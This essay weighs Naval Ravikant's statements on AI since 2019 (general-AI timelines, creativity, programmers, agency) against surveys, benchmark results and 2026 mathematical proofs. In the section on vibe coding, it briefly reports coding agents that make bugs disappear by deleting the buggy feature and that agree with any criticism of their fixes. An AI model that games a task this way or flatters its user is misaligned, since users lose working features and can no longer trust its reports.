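# Naval Ravikant on AI: his claims about creativity, programmers and risk, checked against events

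## The 2019 forecast that general AI would not come in our lifetimes

Naval Ravikant, born in New Delhi in 1974, is an American entrepreneur and investor best known as co-founder and chairman of AngelList, a website where startups raise money and hire staff. He moved to New York as a child, earned degrees in computer science and economics from Dartmouth College in 1995, then moved to Silicon Valley and co-founded the product-review site Epinions. Since 2019 he has made several claims about artificial intelligence on podcasts and on X (formerly Twitter). The four most repeated are that general AI would not come in our lifetimes, that AI is not creative, that it will not replace programmers, and that AI with aims of its own is not a serious worry.

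His remarks reach more people than most investors' do. A thread of tweets on how to get rich made him popular well outside the technology business, and he told Joe Rogan in 2019 that readers had translated it into dozens of languages (Sonix, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). Eric Jorgenson collected his tweets and interviews into a book, *The Almanack of Naval Ravikant* (2020). He has a large following on X, and he talks in short, quotable sentences that people repeat without the argument behind them. *Naval Ravikant on The Joe Rogan Experience*, an admirer's summary written after ChatGPT appeared, says his 2019 views on AI have stood the test of time.

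He also has money in the industry he talks about. Farnam Street's *Naval Ravikant* says he has invested in more than 100 companies, including Uber and Twitter, and by February 2026 he was building a new company called Impossible. An investor like him benefits when the public is relaxed about new technology. But he gains nothing obvious by telling people that general AI is a century away, so his financial interest doesn't explain the forecast, though it is relevant to his claims about risk.

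### Narrow AI, general AI and language models

Narrow AI means a system that is good at one bounded task, such as playing Go or recognising images. General AI, or AGI, means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. People draw the line between the two in different places, which explains much of their disagreement about when general AI will arrive.

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude both run on language models. These programs fit neither category well, because training them on one narrow task, predicting what comes next in a text, gives them a broad range of abilities. Few people outside the field had heard of language models in mid-2019, although OpenAI had announced an early one, GPT-2, that February.

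### What Ravikant told Joe Rogan

Ravikant appeared on *The Joe Rogan Experience* on 4 June 2019. Rogan asked him about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that the presidential candidate Andrew Yang was proposing as an answer to automation. Ravikant thought the problem was imaginary. He dismissed the idea that AI would take over programming and said, "we're nowhere near close to general AI. Not in our lifetimes." When Rogan questioned the last part, Ravikant called the whole subject overblown.

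Ravikant said some clever people believed general AI would come in our lifetimes because they enjoyed foretelling doom, and others because they had lost their religion and wanted an end of history to replace it. This may well be true of certain people, but their motives have no bearing on when general AI will come. He also gave reasons for the forecast itself.

Ravikant argued that the AI advances of the time were all narrow. Programs could pick out an object in a picture or a signal in noise, but nothing they did came near creative thinking. This was a fair enough description of most commercial AI in 2019. He also said that nobody knows how the brain works, and that nobody had managed to model even a single-celled organism such as an amoeba or a paramecium. The usual models treat a neuron as a switch that is on or off, which he thought left out most of the cell's machinery. Because a neuron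 is a living cell and nature uses whatever is available, he reasoned that some of the computing behind our intelligence probably happens inside the cell, and that a faithful copy of a brain would have to include it.

Ravikant then cited "best estimates", without naming their source, that it would take 50 years of Moore's law to simulate the inside of one cell almost perfectly, and probably 100 years to build a brain out of such cells. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, the number would grow about 33 million times in 50 years and about a million billion times in 100. Counting from 2019, these estimates put the simulated cell in 2069, when Ravikant would be 94, and the brain in 2119.

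The two figures don't quite fit together. The second half-century multiplies computing power by another 33 million, but a human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, some 2,600 times as many. Going from one cell to all of them would take about 36 doublings, or 73 years. A company could also get there sooner by buying 2,600 of the machines. Any forecast that counts only the improvement of chips has this weakness, because it ignores how many of them a rich company will pay for.

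But correcting the numbers doesn't show that the people he was arguing with were right. Suppose his estimate of the computing needed for a brain was ten thousand times too high. That is a little over 13 doublings, so the date becomes about 27 years earlier, 2092, when Ravikant would be 117. If general AI requires a simulated brain, accurate to the insides of its cells, then "not in our lifetimes" is reasonable. But his forecast depends on that requirement, and he offered no argument for it.

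Ravikant also said that intelligence develops through feedback from a real environment. A child raised in a concrete cell with no input from outside would not develop properly, he said, and a machine filled with information would be in the same position. He also proposed that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because every intelligence belongs to the environment it evolved in.

That last claim is hard to combine with the forecast. If "general" means able to cope in any environment whatever, then people aren't general either, and the absence of such a machine would be no comfort to anyone whose work a lesser one could do. If it means able to do the range of intellectual work that people do, then people are the proof that it exists, and the claim says nothing about how long a machine will take. (Ravikant has since taken to calling humans "universal explainers", which sounds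 a good deal like general intelligence.)

### Rogan's objection

Although Rogan is not a computer scientist, he identified the missing premise. He asked Ravikant to imagine a machine that stored everything people had ever published or said, including arguments, counterarguments and contradictions, along with the thought patterns of the best minds. The machine would apply logic to this material, improve on the patterns, and eventually start acting on its own.

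Ravikant replied that somebody would first have to simulate a brain-like structure able to hold it all. He said this meant tens of thousands of brains' worth of information, and that nobody could build even one brain in the next two or three decades. Rogan granted this for a physical brain but rightly asked about "something that recreates the abilities of a brain". Ravikant returned to biology, saying that the brain packs its data into three pounds of tissue and can recall it in many different ways, and that computers were nowhere close. He then brought up the child in the concrete cell.

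Rogan tried again with the example of Go, a board game far more complex than chess. A machine had recently beaten the best human players at it. Ravikant said that Go was a closed, artificial game and not a step towards "the unbounded game of life". When Rogan asked whether the machine's success had given him any pause, he said it had, "a little bit".

Developers built language models more or less the way Rogan described. They gathered a large share of the text that people have put online, set up a network of adjustable numbers, and adjusted the numbers until the network predicted the text well. The network is loosely based on neurons, using the kind of on-or-off simplification that Ravikant had called overly simplistic, but it was enough for conversation, translation, programming and a great deal of mathematics. Whether it is enough for general AI is still open, but developers got this far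 without simulating cells.

Ravikant later gave the best reply to his own point about storage. In *A Motorcycle for the Mind* (Naval Podcast, 2026), his transcript of a February 2026 episode, he explains that a model with few adjustable numbers cannot memorise billions of pictures of circles. It does better by learning what a circle is, including pi. Compression pushes the model towards general rules, so a machine that learns from everyone's writing needn't hold tens of thousands of brains' worth of data, because it keeps the regularities and drops most of the rest.

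Ravikant has a better claim to have been right about feedback. Models trained only on text were fluent but unreliable, and developers then added a second kind of training. The model attempts a problem many times, a person or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, also sees the error messages and tries again. Something like the environment Ravikant described has therefore become standard. But it consists mostly of software and checkable answers, which are very different from the physical surroundings of a growing child, and it came after the training on text that he had said would not be enough.

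By 2026 he was describing all this accurately. In the Naval Podcast episode he says that human feedback, access to tools and traditional programming have patched the gaps in what models learn from data. He brings up the computation inside cells again, but now as something "you could argue", alongside the possibility that we haven't found the right program. He doubts that more computing power alone will get current models to invent true scientific theories, but adds that he could be wrong, since the AIs "have been very surprising". He did not revisit or withdraw the 2019 forecast.

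### Who may score a prediction

In a general defence at the start of that episode, Ravikant complained that commentators like to dig up what somebody said five years ago and announce that it was false, when nobody can predict the future. He argued that people who haven't published "risky, narrow, precise predictions" of their own have no basis for saying who was right.

This has some merit, because it is easy to criticize a forecast in hindsight, and showing that one forecaster is more skilled than another requires both their records on similar questions. Some people meet his condition. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, published a detailed essay in August 2021 on what 2026 would look like, and he reviews it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes roughly ten testable predictions a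 year and grades them in public. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

The condition fails as a rule about truth, because a claim can be false whoever checks it. If a man says that it will not rain on Tuesday and it rains, his neighbour can point this out without having published a forecast of his own. The condition is also awkward for Ravikant because his own prediction was neither narrow nor precise. He gave no definition of general AI and no date beyond "our lifetimes".

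To check a claim fairly, we can establish its exact words and date, work out what would have counted against it at the time, and then look at what happened. Ravikant's exact words need some care because Sonix's transcript is automatic. He said that people who expect AI to automate programming "have never" written serious code, but in the transcript he says that he himself never has.

### Where the forecast stands

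Strictly, the forecast is unresolved. A general AI arriving while Ravikant and Rogan are alive would count against it, but as of December 2026 both are alive and there is no agreement that one exists.

Ravikant was more confident than the specialists of the time, but not far out of line with them. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Their combined answers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years, or by about 2061, when Ravikant would be 86 and a listener who was 20 in 2019 would be 62. The survey also asked a similar-sounding question, when machines would automate all human jobs, and the even-odds date was about 120 years away. Ravikant's forecast fits the second estimate but conflicts with the first, at least for his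 younger listeners.

The nearest current equivalent is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled its panel in April and May. It asked about a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, when Ravikant would be about 75, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on other forecasting questions, gave 2047.

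The condition matters, and people who quote the 2050 figure tend to leave it out. Multiplying each chance by 80% gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is rough because the figures are medians of separate answers. The chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, when Ravikant will be in his early eighties. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly even odds that general AI will arrive in his lifetime, and for his younger listeners the forecast looks more likely wrong than right. These odds don't support telling people in 2019 that they didn't have to worry about it.

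*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the predicted dates for general AI from a set of named forecasters. They moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, then mostly later in 2025. Every forecaster who changed position between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. Some of this movement probably reflects changes in mood.

Forecasters have done fairly well on shorter-term questions, and when they missed, they tended to expect too little progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also seems to have expected too little. It forecast that by the end of 2026 the best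 model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The institute notes that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open and more than seven months of the year remained.

Ravikant's claim that general AI was "nowhere near close" has held up less well than his claim that it would not come "in our lifetimes". OSWorld tests models on simple computer tasks in which they must act, see the result and act again, so it is relevant to what Ravikant said about environments. Epoch AI records that the score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% over the period of the 2025 forecasts, while the median forecaster had expected 60%. The tasks are still bounded, and Ravikant could fairly repeat what he said about Go, but they are much closer to ordinary office work than a board game is.

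The case for his side now rests on how uneven AI's abilities are. In the Naval Podcast episode, Ravikant grants that AIs will beat people at a variety of tasks, but he expects them to look "completely incompetent" at others, and says they still can't learn from a single example. To meet the panel's definition, an AI must be able to do 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a few lasting weaknesses of that kind would be enough to keep the question open.

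## Whether AI can be creative

Ravikant dismissed Go as a bounded game and told Rogan that a program's skill at it didn't mean it could "suddenly figure out how to write great poetry". He called creativity "the last frontier". He said automation would eventually take over all non-creative work, and he thought this was good news because machines would meet everyone's basic needs and free people to be creative. He used "creative" broadly. In Sonix's transcript, he counts hosting a podcast as a creative job and says large numbers of adults can retrain for "creative professions". When Rogan complained about people who write enormous Facebook posts, Ravikant replied that they were being creative too, and added, "Let's see an AI do that."

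Ravikant was right that a Go program can't write poetry. But calling creativity "the last frontier" implied that AI would master it after other kinds of work, and language models were producing verse, advertising copy and indignant Facebook posts while cleaning and plumbing still needed people. The claim failed in the everyday sense of "creativity" that he used in 2019. He now defends a narrower claim, which comes largely from the physicist David Deutsch.

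### Deutsch's theory of knowledge

Deutsch works at Oxford and is a pioneer of quantum computing. In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), a podcast interview, Ravikant told Deutsch that his work had been "incredibly influential for me" and that he carries one of his books, *The Fabric of Reality* or *The Beginning of Infinity*, wherever he goes.

Deutsch builds on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People guess at theories rather than deriving them from observations, look for errors in their guesses, and keep whatever survives until something better replaces it. Brett Hall, who presents Deutsch's ideas on Ravikant's podcast, uses gravity as an example in Naval's *The Beginning of Infinity, Part 2* (2021). If every success made Newton's theory more probable, Hall says, physicists should have been most confident in it on the day before the observations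 of 1919 refuted it. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit the theory, but this doesn't undermine Hall's point. On this view, people should look for good explanations, which account for things we can see by means of things we can't.

Deutsch calls humans universal explainers, by analogy with computers. A general-purpose computer with enough memory and time can run any program that any other computer can run. He thinks that, similarly, a being that can explain things at all can in time understand anything, so people could follow even a superintelligence's ideas.

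Deutsch defines creativity as the ability to make new explanations. He argues that nobody has a theory of how it works yet, and that improving chatbots doesn't supply one. Hall repeats Deutsch's saying, "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it." This view still allows for a creative machine. When Deutsch and Ravikant appeared on Tim Ferriss's podcast in March 2023, the subtitle of the episode, *David Deutsch and Naval Ravikant* (2023), included "The Inevitability of Artificial General Intelligence".

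The weak point in Ravikant's argument is his assumption that people must understand a thing before they can build it. Evolution produced human creativity without understanding anything. Developers of language models don't write the program that generates the text. The training process finds it, as Ravikant explains well in the February 2026 episode of the Naval Podcast. Yet in the same episode he says, "If you can't define it, you can't program it." Models can draw good pictures of cats even though nobody has defined what makes a picture of a cat good.

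His slogan also conflicts with Deutsch's view. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files I*, from January 2024, Deutsch says that creativity is "fundamentally impossible to define", because a machine that met the definition would be confined to a formal system. If both men were right, nobody could program creativity, and the general AI that Deutsch expects could never exist. Deutsch's example is Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. A machine given only those rules, he says, could never come up with the theorem. But a language model isn't confined to the rules of arithmetic. Although it follows fixed rules when it runs, as neurons presumably do, it can still describe any formal system in text and reason about it from outside.

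### From no general intelligence to a universal one

In 2019 Ravikant said that there was no such thing as general intelligence. In March 2021 Hall summarised the idea of universal explainers for him, in Naval's *We're at the Beginning of an Infinity of Knowledge* (2021). By December Ravikant was arguing for the idea himself, saying that humans are "maximally capable of understanding". That was eleven months before ChatGPT came out, so its release can't have prompted the change.

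In 2019, Ravikant argued that machines couldn't have general intelligence because nothing did. In 2021, he drew the same conclusion from the claim that only people have it. He may have found a better reason for what he already believed, but the change suggests that his belief never depended much on the original reason.

In the December 2021 episode he also said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, was "parroting", and that people who admired its tweets had picked the good ones out of the garbage. He said the easiest way to expose it was to ask why something was the case and "watch it completely fall apart". This was a good test, and later models pass it, as Ravikant's own comments show. In February 2026 he described AI as a patient tutor that will explain anything "a hundred different ways", and said that he questions it on the basics until he understands them. In January 2024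 he complained that ChatGPT was bad at summarising, because picking out what matters "requires understanding", but two years later he was having AI break down new scientific papers for him until he got the gist.

He also changed his mind about how models learn. In the January 2024 conversation he told Deutsch about an argument he attributed to other people, that a model begins by memorising sums and then, with more computing power, builds a general method of adding. Deutsch rejected this, comparing ChatGPT to students who pass maths tests through practice without learning any maths. By 2026 Ravikant was making the argument himself, with his example of the model that learns what a circle is because it can't memorise billions of circles. He told Chris Williamson in The Singju Post's *44 Harsh Truths About Human Nature* (2025) that he thought he was "still right" about general AI. On how models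 learn, however, he had moved away from Deutsch's view and closer to the evidence.

### What he means by creativity

Ravikant has long disliked the idea that creativity is just mixing existing things together, which he blames on Steve Jobs. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he asked David Deutsch to help him refute it for good. Deutsch said that only the word "just" was false. Creativity, he said, isn't *just* recombination, in the way that people aren't just atoms. Evolution made the pterodactyl through small changes to what already existed, but the ability to fly wasn't hidden somewhere in its ancestors. So Deutsch allows that a new thing can consist of old parts.

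Ravikant gave his own definition of creativity in February 2026, after his co-host, Nivi, brought up AI's solutions to some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nivi suggested that the answers were already embedded in the AI. Ravikant partly agreed. He thought the pieces were probably scattered through the training data, across languages and branches of mathematics, and that the AI had put them together. He didn't consider this real creativity, which he defined as finding an answer "not predictable or foreseeable from the question" or from the elements already known. He said that searching for such an answer by computer would mean guessing "till the end of time".

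Ravikant said AI can paint but can't create a new genre of painting or move people in a truly novel way. He thought it would probably work through long lists of mathematical problems with people asking the right questions, which he called "a very limited form of creativity". But he didn't think AI was anywhere near inventing new scientific theories that turn out to be true. When Nivi objected that a computer only turns a crank, with its input determining its output, Ravikant asked whether brains don't do the same.

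He also admitted that very few humans are creative in his sense, and that even they aren't most of the time. If creativity means doing what Darwin did, AI may well lack it, but so does nearly everyone who will need a job, so his claim about AI no longer supports the reassurance he drew from it in 2019. Under a broader definition that includes hosting a podcast, most people can hope to make a living from creativity, but AI can do a lot of that work too.

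### The mathematics of 2026

Ravikant's definition fitted the record fairly well when he gave it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work.

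Soon afterwards, Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and hadn't yet been to university, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. According to Nature, the solution's strategy surprised specialists, unlike those of earlier AI solutions. Price probably didn't supply the strategy himself. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved a more famous Erdős conjecture, and this case is simple enough to compare with Ravikant's definition.

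OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs. If the grid is shrunk so that five steps make one unit, such a point has twelve others at that distance, because going three steps across and four up also covers one unit. The total then rises to about 6n. Erdős found that a well-chosen scale can raise the number of pairs to about n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant, which grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. Physics World quotes OpenAI as saying that the model brought in "unexpected, sophisticated ideas from algebraic number theory". It also quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar, who says that current models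 are "capable of having original ingenious ideas".

The answer wasn't foreseeable from the question, since Erdős had guessed the opposite. It is harder to say whether it was foreseeable from the known elements. Algebraic number theory is an old subject, and even Erdős's grid depends on number theory, because its best scale depends on how many ways a number can be written as the sum of two squares. Ravikant could argue that the elements were already available. But mathematicians had them for decades without combining them, and blind guessing is unlikely to have produced the result. I think the result meets his definition.

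Anyone can call a proof foreseeable once it has been written down, because each step follows from what came before. That is equally true of human proofs, and a definition of creativity that excludes all of them can't distinguish people from machines. The remark about guessing till the end of time has a similar problem. If we assume that a computer search could have found any answer an AI finds, then no AI can ever be creative.

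The fair way to apply the definition is to ask what specialists expected beforehand. Surprise alone isn't enough, as Deutsch pointed out in January 2024. He had asked ChatGPT for a picture of Socrates with his friends and mentioned that the young Plato was a wrestler. It drew Plato bare-chested, and further instructions to clothe him didn't work. Deutsch hadn't predicted that, but it was only a mistake, whereas a surprising proof is correct.

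Deutsch also said what would change his mind: "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong." He didn't expect AI to prove it "or anything like it". The conjecture, usually called the Riemann hypothesis, dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. An unreleased version of Claude first made progress on a related question about the primes. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Then, in November 2026, the hypothesis itself was proved with the help of AI. Deutsch set this test, not Ravikant, and he could argue that AI helping with a proof doesn't quite count as AI proving it.

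That defence doesn't cover the phrase "anything like it". On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a 20-by-20 table, each combines about 2.4 billion billion products. The permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. A well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year"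 in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

These greater achievements fit Ravikant's definition less neatly than the result about points on a plane. Most specialists already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true and VP and VNP to be different, but they didn't know how to prove either. A definition of creativity that excluded such proofs would also exclude much of the best human mathematics.

Ravikant's own theory of knowledge also suggests that AI can be creative. "Every knowledge creation system works through making guesses and correcting errors," he told Williamson in 2025. A model that proposes a proof, has a program check it, and tries again when the check fails is doing this. In January 2024 Deutsch said that existing systems couldn't use a failed conjecture to make a better one, but by 2026 AI systems did so routinely.

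Ravikant expected AI to get through lists of mathematical problems, but he underestimated how hard the ones it solved would be, and "a very limited form of creativity" now looks like a poor description of the results. His case is stronger on where the problems come from, since people posed all of these. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Before the November proofs, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argued that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. That is now hard to defend for solving problems, but it may still be true of deciding which ones are worth posing.

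### Writing and taste

*A Return to Code* (April 2026) gave a more useful account of what AI can and can't do. Ravikant said models excel where there is plenty of data and a computer can check the answer. Code either passes its tests or fails them, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems without supervision, and mathematics is similar. A computer can't grade an essay that way. A company can hire people to mark essays good or bad, but the marks are only as good as the markers' taste. Ravikant also expected models to do badly in new fields, where there is little data.

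This is better than his definition of creativity because it gives a reason and shows where to look for weaknesses. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes the same divide, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

The experiments on writing mostly support Ravikant, with one large exception, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Porter and Machery showed 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT had written in that poet's style. The readers correctly identified whether a poem was human or AI-written 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group rated the AI's poems higher. Porter and Machery used the first poems the model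 produced, so Ravikant's old complaint about people picking out the good ones doesn't apply. But most of the readers knew little about poetry and seem to have liked the AI's poems because they were easier to follow, so the ratings aren't evidence that the poems were great.

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon used more demanding judges in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). Writers with graduate training and three leading models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and 159 readers compared them without knowing which was which. When the models worked from ordinary instructions, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for quality, where 1 would mean no preference. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete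 works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the style.

So a model can acquire taste, or something experts accept as taste, from good books, without a hired panel of people who have it. Ravikant underrated this in his April account. But the experiment doesn't test his claim about new genres, because the task was to imitate existing authors' styles.

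Ravikant has also said that ten copies of one model talking to each other are like ten people with the same brain. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found something similar in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They had 293 people write very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. Their similarity matters more to a claim about founding genres than their average creativity rating does.

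Nobody can yet test that claim properly. A new genre needs other artists to take it up, and critics often dislike it at first. The Impressionists got their name from a hostile review in 1874. Nearly all human painters would fail the test as well. A new scientific theory may also take years to confirm, though evidence can eventually settle whether it is right. As of December 2026, AI has produced no theory comparable to natural selection, so Ravikant's statement that it wasn't near this still holds. His doubt that more computing power alone would be enough is harder to judge, because developers keep changing how they train their models while making them bigger.

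## Whether AI will replace programmers

In 2019 Ravikant considered programming creative work, so he expected it to survive automation. He told Rogan that the people predicting otherwise had never written serious code. "Coding is thinking," he said. In his view, an AI that could program as well as humans would be "an AI that just took over the world" and the end of the human species.

Some of the people who predicted otherwise had written a lot of code. Jack Dorsey, who worked as a programmer before he co-founded Twitter, told Andrew Yang in May 2020 that AI threatened programming jobs too. According to Slashdot's *Jack Dorsey Tells Andrew Yang*, he expected it to make things difficult for beginners.

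Ravikant also told Rogan that he couldn't see automation in the employment figures. He asked why unemployment was at a record low if an apocalypse was under way. The US rate was about 3.6%, the lowest in roughly fifty years. This was a fair reply to the claim that jobs had already gone, but Yang was mostly worried about later losses. Ravikant recommended retraining for people who did lose their work, and he saw programming as work that would be safe from automation. In Sonix's transcript, he praises online boot camps and coding schools, including some that paid their students to attend, and suggests that society could fund a year of retraining every four, six or ten years.

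### An AI that programs as well as people

Ravikant didn't explain how an AI would get from programming to ruling the world. Presumably he thought that a machine able to program as well as people could also think as well as people, and could then rewrite itself to become much cleverer. His claim was conditional, and we can now check most of it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon on a set of mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate of doubling, they would reach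 a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027. An employer would want a success rate well above half, but the people METR tested aren't perfect either, and models usually match or beat them on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

Working programmers do more than tasks with checkable answers. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure doesn't measure how much human work was left, because "steer" could mean anything from a one-line correction to a day of argument.

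AI programs about as well as skilled people on bounded tasks and hasn't taken over the world, so Ravikant's conditional is false. He could reply that he meant the whole job, including deciding what to build and maintaining it for years. AI can't yet do all of that unaided, so on this reading the conditional remains untested.

Ravikant wrongly treated programming as one ability that brings all the others with it. Models became good at code early because a computer can check it, and they didn't become equally good at everything else. Human-level programming is also not enough to take over the world, since millions of people already have that skill and none of them has done so.

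### The tweets of 2025

Ravikant made a much better argument on 3 January 2025, when he tweeted that AI "won't replace programmers" but would "make it easier for programmers to replace everyone else". (The Naval Podcast page links to the tweet, whose ID number encodes the date.) When somebody objected that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, says AI writes code, Ravikant answered, "Calculators can do math per CEO of Texas Instruments." The blog post *AI Can Build Apps Like Calculators Can Do Math* quotes the exchange with approval.

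He is right to distrust a salesman, but his joking comparison does little to support his case. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and machines eliminated that job. Mathematicians benefited greatly from the same machines. The dispute is over whether programmers are more like the mathematicians or the human computers.

He defended the tweet that September while talking with Eric Jorgenson in Metacast's *My Conversation with Naval on Building Judgement* (2025). He said software engineers would benefit because they think in a structured way and always use the latest tools. AI lets them apply those habits to more and more problems, such as self-driving cars. He called people who say that programming is dead "idiots", and cited as proof the hundred-million-dollar packages that Mark Zuckerberg was offering to individual machine-learning engineers.

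Those packages show that a few programmers have become extremely valuable, but not how many programmers will have jobs. Ravikant often conflates the two because he is mainly interested in leverage, his word for whatever multiplies the effect of one person's work. If one engineer with AI can do the work of ten, that engineer has more leverage, but the other nine may lose their jobs.

### Entrepreneurs and agency

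On 9 February 2025 Ravikant tweeted that "No entrepreneur is worried about an AI taking their job." A year later he admitted that this was "glib in multiple ways", but defended it. He said entrepreneurs have no job to steal because they are trying to build a product and serve a market, which is so difficult that any AI able to help is an ally. He also argued that AI can't do this alone because it has no desires or survival instinct of its own, and so lacks agency.

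The first part is true only of an entrepreneur with no competitors. In the same Naval Podcast episode, Ravikant predicts that AI will destroy software companies of 5, 10 or 20 people, because customers will build the product themselves or a bigger company will add it to its own. The founders of those companies are entrepreneurs with reason to worry. He had told Jorgenson that an entrepreneur might lose out to another entrepreneur who uses AI better. Most programmers who lose work to AI will lose it in much the same way, to someone who uses AI better.

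A different problem with the argument from agency is that a program can do work without wanting anything, even if people do that work because they want something. Chess programs, for example, win without wanting to. Ravikant seemed to drop the argument four months later in *The AI Industrial Revolution* (Naval, 2026), a group conversation. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-interface company, said there that human success would soon depend 70% on agency and 30% on intelligence. Ravikant put it at 99% intelligence and 1% agency, "because the agents will exercise the agency". He said he sometimes asks his coding agent which feature to build next.

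He may have been using the word in two senses, since carrying out a plan is different from having a purpose. A person still has to want the company to exist. But if agents can choose and build the features, that person has a much smaller job than the one he described in February.

### Why he thought engineers would keep their advantage

In February 2026 Ravikant asked whether traditional software engineering was dead and answered, "Absolutely not." By then he was enthusiastic about vibe coding, making software by describing it to a coding agent in ordinary language. He thought it would produce a great many new apps, but that trained engineers would still "run circles around vibe coders".

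His first reason was that "all abstractions are leaky". In computing, an abstraction hides detail so that people can ignore it. Somebody who saves a file doesn't need to know how the disk stores it. The abstraction leaks when the hidden detail causes trouble, for example when the disk fills up and the file won't save. A coding agent is an abstraction over code. Its user sees only plain English until something goes wrong, and then it helps to understand the code.

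In an April transcript, Ravikant gave a good example of a leak. Agents sometimes fix a bug by removing the feature that had it, which looks like success to a user who only sees that the error has gone. When he tells an agent that its fix was a hack, it apologises and agrees, but he says it would do so even if the fix was sound. The apology is therefore no evidence that the fix was bad, and the user has to be able to judge the code, or at least its design.

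His second reason was that some problems are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in a model's training data. Models have seen many examples of reversing a linked list, a standard exercise for students, so they do it very well. He thought people would still have to write code by hand for new kinds of chip, for programs that must run extremely fast, and for anything truly new. He added that this might change as models got more examples or learned to reason more abstractly. METR's results on optimisation tasks suggest that fast code, at least, was a poor example of work that would still need people.

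Both reasons support the claim that a good engineer gets more out of AI than an amateur does, but neither shows that companies will need as many engineers.

### Rebuilding Airchat

Ravikant, who hadn't programmed seriously in decades, says coding agents reached an inflection point around December 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. He had mixed results with earlier agents, but he found that this one stayed on track, could build a whole app, and felt like a fast, almost free junior programmer. He was soon spending a couple of hours a night on it instead of reading, scrolling and playing video games.

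Ravikant made an app to track his workouts and a private app store to deliver it to his phone. His main project was Airchat, a social app for talking by voice and video. He had built the original with eight or nine engineers, who worked hard for nine to twelve months and released a couple of versions. It didn't quite succeed, so he sold it, returned the investors' money and gave the team what he called "nice packages". He was now rebuilding it from scratch with AI agents and no team.

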